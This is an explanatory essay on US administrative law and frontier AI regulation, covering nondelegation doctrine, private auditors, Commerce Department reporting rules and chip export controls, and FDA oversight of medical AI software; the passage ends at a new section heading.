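The Supreme Court has not tightened the intelligible-principle test since *Consumers' Research*. In June 2026 it declined to hear a refrigerant company's challenge to a 2020 law that requires the EPA to cut hydrofluorocarbon use by 85 percent by 2036. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* describes this as passing up a chance to change or replace the test. Only four votes are needed to hear a case, so the three *Consumers' Research* dissenters apparently either could not find a fourth or did not want to hear this one. The Court does not endorse a law by declining to hear a challenge to it.

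Kavanaugh's concurrence suggested a narrower reform, a stricter test for delegations to independent agencies, whose heads the president could not freely fire. Delegations to the president worried him less. A year later, *Trump v. Slaughter* mostly removed his concern by letting the president fire those heads. *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality of Executive Agencies* (Somin 2026) raises the possibility that agencies Congress meant to be independent are now unlawful altogether. Congress could avoid that argument by putting a new AI regulator under the president's control from the start.

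Kavanaugh also thought the nondelegation doctrine should be weaker in national security and foreign policy, where the president has constitutional powers of his own. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees with Gorsuch that broad delegations over emergencies and national security invite abuse, but disagrees with his remedy. If Kavanaugh and Farber are both right, the doctrine offers the least protection where abuse is a particular danger, which includes much of the government's power over frontier AI.

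### Two versions of an AI statute

One hypothetical statute tells an agency to prevent frontier AI models from creating "an unreasonable risk of catastrophe". In deciding what is unreasonable, the agency must consider how likely the harm is, how many people it could kill, what safeguards would cost, and what benefits people would lose if the agency restricted the model. A second hypothetical statute says only that the agency "may prohibit the release of any frontier AI model".

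The shorter version would probably fail. Like the petroleum provision from 1935, it lets the agency forbid something, but Congress has not said when the agency should. A judge could not tell whether the agency had broken the law by banning a model for giving answers the president disliked. But the court would first search the rest of the act for guidance. If the act opened with findings about biological weapons, judges might decide that the agency could ban only models that help people make such weapons, and uphold the act on that basis.

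The version with factors would probably survive. It sets a clear goal, and "unreasonable risk of catastrophe" limits the agency about as much as "requisite to protect the public health" limits the EPA. The Court approved that phrase in 2001 even though air quality standards affect the whole economy.

A developer could still argue that the statute gives the agency too little guidance for the power it grants. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the three main opinions in *Consumers' Research* all stress that guidance should be proportionate to power, and lower courts may develop the idea. Blocking the most capable models is a great deal of power, and nobody knows how to weigh a small chance of a pandemic against faster medical research. Gorsuch might well see this as another comparison between things that have no common measure. Congress could strengthen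 the statute by defining a catastrophe, for example by a minimum number of deaths, and by listing what the agency may do to prevent one.

Congress could also try to satisfy Gorsuch by forbidding the release of any model that the agency finds would substantially help an amateur build a biological weapon. The agency would mainly be finding a fact, which the older limits he favors allow. But the statute would not cover dangers that Congress had not thought of.

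A court might also read the instruction to "consider" the factors as making each one a requirement, as Kagan did with the FCC's criteria. The agency might then have to show that a catastrophe was likely before it could act, which would prevent it from addressing unlikely disasters, even enormous ones. Courts need not adopt that reading, since the FCC's criteria were part of a definition. Congress could rule it out by writing that no single factor is decisive, but that would give the agency more freedom to balance the factors, which would strengthen Gorsuch's objection.

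### Auditors, industry standards and the final say

The challengers' complaint about the private company concerned a separate limit, on delegating government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. It called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because private companies may have interests opposed to those of the people they regulate. Congress then let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices that an agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this in 1940 because the agency made the decision.

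Kagan thought the phone fund was like the 1940 arrangement. The FCC appoints the private company's board, approves its budget and forbids it to make policy. It also reviews the company's projections before setting the rate. The challengers called this review a rubber stamp. Kagan answered that the number of projections the FCC rejects is irrelevant, as long as none can take effect without its approval. She also rejected the Fifth Circuit's combination theory, reasoning that giving an agency too much discretion and letting a private body govern are different problems, so two lawful arrangements do not become unlawful when combined. Justice Jackson joined the opinion but doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

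Appeals courts have since disagreed about how far an agency's final say must extend. A 2020 law lets a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, propose national rules on doping and racetrack safety and help enforce them. The Sixth Circuit recounts that three appeals courts had accepted the rulemaking part by 2024, but one of them, the Fifth Circuit, struck down the law because the Authority could enforce it "without the FTC's say-so". The Supreme Court told all three to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit again found private enforcement unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026). The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in September that the appeals courts were divided on private enforcement.

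An AI law that relied on outside auditors, as some of the 2026 bills would, could run into the same dispute. The law would probably survive a challenge if auditors only tested a model and reported to an agency, which then decided whether the developer could release it. It would be more vulnerable if a developer needed an auditor's certificate to release a model and no official could overrule a refusal. Congress could largely fix this by letting developers appeal to the agency, just as people can appeal the phone fund administrator's decisions to the FCC. A law that let auditors punish developers on their own authority would face the Fifth Circuit's objection.

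Congress should take similar care with industry standards. If it copies an existing standard into a statute, it has made the choice itself. If it requires developers to follow whatever an industry group publishes next year, the largest AI companies could end up writing rules for their smaller rivals, as the coal producers did. An agency should have to adopt each new version before that version binds anyone. Even then, a due process objection might remain. Gorsuch noted that most directors of the company that runs the phone-subsidy fund represent groups with a financial stake in it, and that this might violate due process, an argument the Court did not consider.

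The agency can have the final say without checking much. An agency as small as CAISI could approve nearly every audit it received without violating the rule on private delegation, though it would still need good reasons for any decision a developer challenged.

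## The Commerce Department's rules on large models and AI chips

The Commerce Department has tried to regulate frontier AI under two statutes. It proposed reporting rules for developers under the Defense Production Act, and courts could have reviewed those rules in the usual way. It also controls exports of chips and models under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which leaves judges very little to review.

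### Reports on large training runs

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls, sent these companies a mandatory survey. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register that September, would create an ongoing duty to report.

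The duty would have covered anyone in the United States who planned to train a model within six months using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would also have covered anyone who acquired a cluster of machines that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. They would have had to notify BIS every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. BIS wanted to know about training plans, who held the model's weights, and how the company protected both from theft. It also wanted the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Those tests might show whether a model could help amateurs make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

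The proposal would have required developers only to file reports. They would not have needed permission to train or release a model, whatever they reported. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork.

### A supply law from the Korean War

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so the president could get what the military needed from private industry. The act lets the president demand whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act, including information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. Commerce has long used this power to survey industries.

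BIS argued that makers of military aircraft, radar and security software already use AI, so the government needed to know who could build the best models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for the military. Enemies might also use such models to develop weapons, and BIS wanted the red-teaming results to help the government decide whether to invest in defenses.

Critics objected that BIS's proposed reporting rule turned the Defense Production Act, a wartime supply law, into a safety law. The objection is weak for the questions about who has large computing clusters and what they plan to train, which resemble an ordinary industrial survey. It is stronger for the questions about red-teaming. Whether a chatbot could help an amateur grow a pathogen has little to do with whether American companies can supply the army, and BIS connected the two only through the possibility of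 future investments. Unlike a study, the reporting duty also had no end date.

The act does not exempt its rules from judicial review under the APA, so a developer could have sued, and the judge would have decided what "national defense" covers without deferring to BIS. But courts must still respect wording like "in his discretion" after *Loper Bright*. The rule also shows few signs of raising a major question, since it would have required a few thousand hours of paperwork from at most 15 companies. Its core would probably have survived, though a court might have struck down the questions about biological weapons.

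No court had to decide the question, because President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, and the duty never took effect. The revocation removed the instruction to write the rule but did not change the statute, so a later president could try again if Congress keeps renewing it.

### What a compute threshold measures

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model's weights) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or roughly 10²⁶. A cluster that just met BIS's other threshold could do this in a million seconds, or just under twelve days, running constantly at full speed,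 but in practice it would take some weeks.

Regulators care about what a model can do, but they can't test a model before it exists. Developers have to plan their computing in advance, however, and models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. A compute threshold is therefore an early and fairly easy way to guess which models might be dangerous. It also lets most people see that the rule doesn't apply to them. BIS defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its performance at dangerous tasks, but the duty to notify depended only on the compute threshold.

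A model's total depends on how operations are counted. BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, since a developer could otherwise have halved its total. The 2023 order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because a small specialized model can still be dangerous. BIS included fine-tuning in its definition of training but did not explain whether a developer had to add the operations from a later round of fine-tuning to those from the original run.

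As a threshold like this gets out of date, it can cover models that are no longer worth worrying about and miss others that are. In 2024, BIS thought that 10²⁶ exceeded the computation used to train all or virtually all models in use. If the largest training runs grew fourfold every year, they would be 64 times as large after three years, and the rule would cover many companies well behind the leaders. Developers also learn to get the same abilities from less computation. They can train a small model on the output of a large one, or let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, which uses computation that a training threshold doesn't count.

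Companies can also design chips to stay within a numerical limit. In October 2022, Commerce restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had slower connections but was otherwise much like a restricted chip. A year later, Commerce dropped the limit on connections and wrote a new test based on processing power. If Congress had put the 2022 limits in a statute, Commerce would have needed Congress to change them.

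The 2023 order sensibly directed Commerce to update its thresholds as technology advanced, but each update would normally need another round of notice and comment. Commerce could replace its chip limits quickly because export law exempts them from that procedure.

### The words that give Commerce discretion

The Export Control Reform Act, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, requires the president to control exports of items under US jurisdiction. Commerce does most of this, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments. It decides which items to control and which foreign companies threaten national security, and it can attach conditions to a license or revoke it. It can also notify a single company that a license is required, without writing a general rule. Its power extends to transfers of items to foreigners inside the United States, which helps explain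 how the June order on two Anthropic models could affect users in America.

The act lets Commerce collect any information it needs for these purposes, so the department might have been able to base a narrower version of the reporting rule on export law. The act's list of powers ends with "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the act, unless prohibited by law.

The U.S. Code exempts the powers that officials exercise under the act from the main parts of the APA, with two exceptions. The exemption covers notice and comment, as well as sections 701 to 706, which let people challenge agency action in court. Roberts based *Loper Bright* on section 706, so the decision's main argument does not apply to export controls. Congress did require the president to notify two of its committees before any change to the export regulations and to explain the reasons.

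### Suing without the APA

A company can still argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. Courts heard such claims long before the APA. To win, the company must show that Congress has not expressly barred all judicial review, that it has no other way to bring the claim, and that Commerce plainly violated a clear and mandatory prohibition, which takes more than an ordinary mistake about what the statute means.

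In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (Millett, 2022), FedEx challenged the department's view that a carrier can be liable for "aiding and abetting" a violation it did not know about. Commerce had accused FedEx of helping customers ship aircraft parts without a license to a French firm and a Pakistani nuclear institute, both on its list of restricted buyers. FedEx's software had flagged a recipient only if the name matched the list exactly. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued and asked the D.C. Circuit to review the department's view roughly as a court would under Chevron. The court refused, calling an ultra vires claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in football. Most companies thought Chevron deference helped the government, but Chevron review would have given FedEx a better chance than its ultra vires claim did.

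Eleven days later, the same court decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022). Commerce had put the company, which runs a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region, on the restricted list for using forced labor. The company denied this and argued that Congress had told Commerce to list foreign companies over weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and threats to critical infrastructure, and had mentioned human rights only in a separate paragraph on foreign policy. The court answered that "any other action as is necessary" was broad enough to cover human rights, and that nothing in the act clearly prohibited the listing. It added that judges owe the executive extra deference on national security and foreign affairs.

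Changji Esquel's argument resembles that of the herring companies, which also relied on a list in the statute. Under ordinary review, a judge looking for the best reading might well have agreed with Changji Esquel. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the company's rules of interpretation can settle close cases, but held that they could not establish a clear prohibition.

Both rulings came before *Loper Bright*, and Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, argues that the decision should concern BIS because the bureau relies on terms as broad as "national security" and keeps expanding them without clear justification. The criticism of the bureau's reasoning seems fair, but the bureau probably faces little danger in court. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), a year after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court repeated the line about the Hail Mary pass and applied a similarly strict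 test. The end of Chevron deference made ordinary review harder for agencies but left ultra vires review largely unchanged. An administration that wants to restrict AI therefore has more reason than before to try to do so through export law.

A developer could also bring a constitutional claim, as FedEx did without success in the trial court, and might argue that model weights are a form of speech. It could also cite one fairly clear prohibition in the act. Commerce may not use export controls on items that IEEPA puts out of the president's reach, including "informational materials" such as publications and films. But a file of weights is not much like a film, and a judge who has to find a plain violation would probably not find one.

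### The January 2025 rule and its successors

A week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), the rule required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with various exceptions, and changed a program that approves foreign data centers in advance. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, while most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import.

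The framework also controlled the weights of certain advanced models for the first time, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) notes. These controls applied only to closed-weight models, whose weights are not published, and again used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But they exempted any closed model less powerful than the best model with published weights. That exemption would have grown as open models improved, so the rule might have remained suitable for longer than one based only on a fixed number.

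The Bureau of Industry and Security used its exemption to act quickly. According to its *advanced compute resources* page (2025), the framework took effect on publication, though exporters had 120 days to comply with most of it. The public could comment only after publication. By contrast, the reporting proposal of September 2024 was still unfinished four months later.

The Trump administration withdrew the framework just as quickly. In May 2025, shortly before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It promised a formal notice and a replacement later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The APA would normally have required notice and comment for the repeal.

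By late 2026, much of the policy consisted of decisions about particular chips and buyers. Commerce considers applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, but not applications for the newer and more powerful Blackwell generation. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that Commerce restricted seven Asian firms in November 2026 while federal investigators looked into whether chips had reached China illegally. The June order on the two Anthropic models shows that Commerce can also restrict a model without a general rule on weights.

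### What the discretion costs

There are good reasons for giving Commerce this freedom. A foreign buyer that learned of a chip restriction during a comment period could stock up before it took effect. Evidence about smuggling often comes from spies, and the government may not want to produce it in court. Commerce also needs to respond when a company designs a chip to fall just under a limit.

One drawback of this discretion is that companies can't plan around the rules. A company that began preparing for the January 2025 framework had wasted much of that work within four months. Another drawback is that the department can use its discretion to bargain. In August 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell a weaker chip, the H20, to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it made a similar arrangement for the H200. According to a letter from two senior Democrats,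 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), Nvidia's chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, the government collects a 25 percent tariff when they arrive, and Commerce then licenses their export to China.

Wyden and Neal call this an apparent export tax, which the Constitution forbids. The Export Control Reform Act also prohibits any fee for considering a license application. The administration can answer that it collects an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The deal does take that form, but it is hard to see how a chip bound for China threatens national security by passing through the United States. The ban on fees is so clear that it might even support an ultra vires claim, but the obvious party to bring one is Nvidia,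 which wanted the licenses.

The allegations about enforcement are more serious and center on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips since June 2024 and that officials suspect of diverting some to China. A letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in November cites reports that Commerce handed its investigation to the Justice Department, and that the investigation changed after Nvidia's representatives contacted Commerce officials. Insiders told CBS News that cases had "died inside Commerce" (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, 2026). Wyden and Neal add that Commerce approved sales to Chinese companies that had no physical presence at their listed addresses.

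Nvidia may also have influenced the rules. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reports that Senator Andy Kim said the company's general counsel had testified to having direct access to shape export rules before Commerce issued them, and to sharing drafts with Chinese companies. With notice and comment, Nvidia's critics would also have seen the draft and Commerce would have had to answer them, though private lobbying, which is common at every agency, would still have been possible.

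The consultation the act requires was not much of a check either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had agreed to put Megaspeed on a list of companies that raise national security concerns, but that Commerce "has the pen". The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he misses a hearing on December 17.

Congress could repeal the APA exemption, but this would only partly help. The complaints about Nvidia are that Commerce was too lenient, and courts rarely hear such complaints. Judicial review would have given FedEx and Changji Esquel a fairer hearing, but it would not have done much about Megaspeed. Closer supervision by Congress would probably do more about leniency, as would requiring Commerce to publish its licensing decisions and its reasons, with secret material removed.

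### The chip provisions in the defense bill

Congress is now close to taking back some of the discretion. In July 2026 lawmakers moved three export control measures into the annual defense bill, and China objected, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes. His was the last approval the measures needed to go into the final package, which Congress had not passed by December 5. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them:

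- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and it also targets Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in foreign data centers.
- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
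- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

The ban gives Commerce no discretion over the chips it covers, so a deal like the one over the H200 would be illegal for Blackwell. Its time limit also deals with the aging problem, because Congress will have to revisit the question by the time Blackwell is an older generation. The tracking requirement gives Commerce a new job but leaves most of the details open. If Congress puts that requirement in the Export Control Reform Act and leaves the exemption alone, chipmakers that think Commerce has gone too far will have little more recourse than FedEx had.

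The 30-day window may turn out to be the weakest part. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a bill, which the president can veto. To stop a license that the president's own Commerce Department wanted to grant, Congress would therefore need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

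## The Food and Drug Administration and medical AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much firmer powers over medical AI than Commerce claimed over AI under the Defense Production Act. Congress has specified in detail which products need the FDA's permission, and companies can challenge its decisions under the APA. People who want the government to license frontier models therefore often cite the FDA as an example. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for how such licensing might work, calls for "earnest consideration" of requiring developers to get approval for their models. But the FDA's powers have limits. In 2025 it lost a major case over its attempt to regulate laboratory tests under statutory language that Congress wrote for devices in general.

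### How software becomes a device

The federal definition of a medical device lists seven things, including an "instrument", a "machine", a "contrivance" and an "in vitro reagent" (a chemical for testing samples outside the body), plus any "other similar or related article". The maker must also intend the product for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The list doesn't mention software, but in 2016 Congress excluded some kinds of software from the definition, which would have been pointless if software could never be a device.

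The FDA judges a product's intended use largely from what the maker says about it in labels and advertising. Suppose one company sells a language model as a writing assistant, and another sells the same model to hospitals as a tool for spotting sepsis. Only the second product is a medical device, even though some doctors will ask the writing assistant about sepsis.

The FDA's requirements for a medical device depend on its risk. Low-risk devices rarely need the FDA's permission before they are sold. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, a process called 510(k) clearance. High-risk devices generally need full approval, based on evidence that they are safe and effective.

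In September 2026 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that about three quarters were for radiology. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96 percent of the 1,247 devices on an earlier version had gone through 510(k) clearance, in which the FDA compares a product with existing devices. This is much less demanding than the full approval that people tend to imagine when they propose "an FDA for AI".

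The Medical Futurist also reports that none of the authorized devices used generative AI or a large language model. This is hard to confirm from FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, where the agency asks makers to include more information in their public summaries so that it can identify devices with language-model functions in a future update.

### The software Congress excluded

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took five kinds of software function out of the device definition. Four are fairly mundane, such as hospital administration and electronic patient records. The fifth is some "clinical decision support", meaning software that helps doctors and other health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that such software escapes regulation only if it meets four conditions:

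- It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published treatment guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The last condition is hard for AI to meet, because even a model's developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they built the software, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also considers how quickly the doctor must act, since people in a hurry are more likely to accept a computer's suggestion. Software that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke from blood pressure, smoking history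 and similar facts can meet this condition, but software that predicts either event within the next 24 hours cannot.

The third condition has caused more argument. The FDA reads "recommendations" to mean options for the doctor to consider, so software that gives a single answer does not meet the condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, thought it imposed requirements that were not in the statute.

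In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance. It kept its reading of the law but announced that it would not enforce the law against single-answer software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. It did not define "clinically appropriate". Under this policy, the FDA will not enforce the law against a program that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and recent hospital stays. If the program also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it remains a fully regulated device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the FDA made changes this large without asking for public comment.

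Without Chevron deference, the FDA's reading of "recommendations" as more than one option might well lose in court, since the statute doesn't obviously require that. But a company has little reason to sue over a product that the FDA has promised to leave alone, and a patient group that sued for more enforcement would probably fail, so courts might not rule on the reading for years. The FDA still considers these products devices, so a later administration could start enforcing the law against them.

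The 2016 act also lets the FDA bring excluded decision-support software back into the definition if it finds that using the software is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The FDA must first publish a proposed order and take comments. Because Congress expressly delegated this power, a company would have more trouble challenging such an order than challenging the FDA's reading of "recommendations".

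### Updating a device within agreed limits

A maker that significantly changes a device normally has to submit a new application to the FDA. This process suits a hip implant better than an AI device, which its maker might want to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in the plan, the FDA reviews it along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommended that plans for AI devices describe the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

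Suppose a company sells software that flags possible bleeding in the brain on CT scans. It trained the software on scans from two brands of scanner and wants to add a third.

1. The company applies for clearance of the current version and includes a plan to retrain it on new scans, including some from the third brand.
2. The plan sets a test. On 2,000 scans that the company has kept out of training, each new version must find at least 92 percent of bleeds and correctly clear at least 90 percent of healthy scans. It must reach both figures for each brand separately.
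3. The company explains what could go wrong. For instance, the software might improve on the new scanner and get worse on the old ones, which is why the test treats each brand separately.
4. The FDA reviews the software and the plan together. The current version has to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, and the updated one has to remain substantially equivalent to the older device that the FDA compared it with. The FDA can reject the plan or ask for a harder test.
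5. A year later the company retrains the software. The new version finds 95 percent of bleeds overall but only 88 percent on the third brand, so the company cannot release it under the plan.
6. After more training, the software finds at least 93 percent on every brand and also passes the test on healthy scans. The company updates the instructions and releases it without asking the FDA again.

If the company later wanted the software to detect tumors, it would need a new application, because the plan covered only bleeding.

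This is a bounded delegation, in which the company, as the expert, decides freely within limits the FDA has set in advance. Congress could do something similar for fine-tuned copies of frontier models. A developer could release a copy without another review if it passed tests that an agency had approved for the original, so nobody would have to argue about whether the copy was a "new model".

### The ruling on laboratory tests

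The FDA has had much more trouble with laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. They include some genomic tests for cancer and most screening tests for newborns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Rules FDA Lacks Authority to Regulate Laboratory Developed Tests* (2025). For decades the FDA maintained that these tests were devices but mostly chose not to enforce the law against them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to end that policy over about four years. The rule added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a ..." to the agency's definition of diagnostic products. Two trade and professional associations and some of their members sued.

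The FDA set out its technical case in its *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). In the 1970s, laboratories mostly made simple tests in small numbers for local patients. Now many run complex tests in large volumes for people across the country. The FDA had found tests that produced many false positives, which can lead to dangerous and unnecessary treatment, and others that missed disease. Some looked for a factor with "no clear relevance" to the illness in question. The agency no longer saw a good reason to treat laboratories' tests differently from those that other companies sold as kits, though it did not claim that all laboratories made bad tests.

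The FDA argued that a test is a physical system of chemicals and instruments that work together to produce a result. Nobody disputed that a kit sold to laboratories was a device, and the FDA thought it should not matter who made the system or how they charged for it. It also cited a 1969 Supreme Court decision that the act's coverage should be "as broad as its literal language".

On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court in eastern Texas struck down the rule. He regarded a laboratory-developed test as a service that a laboratory performs at a doctor's request. Judges often read a word in light of its neighbors, and everything on the statutory list of devices is a physical object, so he concluded that "apparatus" and "contrivance" did not cover a procedure or a professional service. He read "other similar or related article" as covering only other physical objects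 of the same kind. He also noted that the act applies to devices introduced into interstate commerce, and that Congress had passed a separate law for laboratories. When Congress strengthened that law in 1988, the legislative record often mentioned overlap with Medicare and state rules but never suggested a role for the FDA.

The FDA seems to have the better argument about the equipment, since the chemicals and machines a laboratory uses are still physical objects. The judge's point about commerce is stronger, because a kit maker ships its product to customers, while a laboratory that runs its own test sends them only a result.

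Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) stresses that the judge relied on *Loper Bright* to interpret the statute himself. After that, the FDA's evidence about inaccurate tests could not help it much, because it showed why someone should regulate the tests but not that Congress had told the FDA to do so. The FDA also argued that it had read the statute the same way for decades. A consistent reading can be given weight under *Skidmore*, but the FDA's consistency was less persuasive than it sounds, because laboratories had little reason to contest a power that the agency rarely used.

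It isn't clear that Chevron deference would have saved the rule. Judge Jordan thought the statute clearly excluded laboratory services, so he could have stopped at Chevron's first step. The FDA thought the statute clearly supported its own reading. A different judge might have taken that disagreement as a sign of ambiguity and deferred to the agency.

The FDA did not appeal, as the blood-bank association AABB noted in *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). In September 2025 it removed the ten words, using the good cause exception to skip notice and comment. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) estimates that losing the rule will cost the public about $3.7 billion a year in benefits and save about $1.4 billion. The ranges around these estimates overlap, and the estimates leave out any effect on innovation, so the rule might have done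 more harm than good. But the judge had no reason to weigh costs and benefits when deciding what a device is. Congress could still expressly give the FDA this power. In 2022 the Senate included a bill to do this in a larger FDA bill, but the final law left it out.

National Law Review's *District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule* (2025) argues that the ruling opens the door to challenges over other "services" that the FDA regulates as devices. A company that analyzes scans on its own servers and sends back a report might bring such a challenge. It would have a harder case than the laboratories did, because Congress has addressed software more directly than it ever has laboratory-developed tests. The 2016 act refers to software "functions" and excludes only some of them from the definition of a device.

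### Licensing a model without an intended use

Developers of frontier models could easily make the same argument as the laboratories. They mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access, much as a laboratory keeps its equipment and sells results. If Congress required a license for any dangerous AI "product" or "article", a developer might argue that it sells only a service. Congress could prevent this argument by naming models, their weights and access to them in the statute.

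The case also shows a risk of starting slowly. An AI agency might sensibly ignore most models in its first years and regulate more as they became more capable. If it relied on unwritten discretion to do so, companies could later argue that it had never had the power to regulate them. Congress could let the agency grant exemptions and withdraw them when it finds a serious danger, as Congress did with decision-support software.

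Other parts of the FDA's system depend on a product's intended use, and these transfer poorly to general-purpose AI. If a company wants to sell a drug for migraine, the FDA knows which patients should be in the trial, what counts as success, and roughly which side effects are tolerable. A general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and helps with homework, and no trial could cover everything people will ask of it. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?*, which *Certified Safe* cites, lists the difficulty of defining the regulated product as one reason FDA-style approval might fit frontier AI poorly.

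An agency could instead test AI models for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. That seems feasible, but passing would mean much less than FDA approval does, because it would not show that a model was useful or that it was safe in ways nobody had tested.

The developer's description of a model should also matter less. A company can often keep its software out of device law by not selling it for medical purposes, which is reasonable when the main worry is that doctors and patients will trust its claims. But if a model can help make a weapon, forbidding that use doesn't make the model safer. So a licensing statute would have to cover models based on what they can do, or on a rough substitute such as a compute threshold.

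The 510(k) route also would not suit the most advanced models well. Developers build them to do things that earlier models could not, so similarity to an older model is weak evidence of safety, though it might be enough for a smaller model. In the CT example, the change plan's test measures the main dangers, which are that the software misses a bleed or flags a healthy scan. But further training under a change plan could give a general model a dangerous ability that the agreed tests did not look for, so an agency would have to limit the amount and kind of training as well as set tests.

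The timing of checks might also have to change. The FDA's main checks come before a company tests a risky product on people and before the company sells it. A frontier model could do harm before either stage if someone stole its weights or the developer used it internally to run other systems. A license required only for public release would come too late for those risks.

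## Federal agencies and the attempt to override state AI laws

The laboratories won against the FDA because a judge concluded that Congress had not given the agency authority over their tests. An administration that wants less regulation can lose on the same argument. President Trump has asked federal agencies to override state AI laws, and an agency needs authority from Congress to do that, just as it does to write its own rules.

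### The December 2025 order

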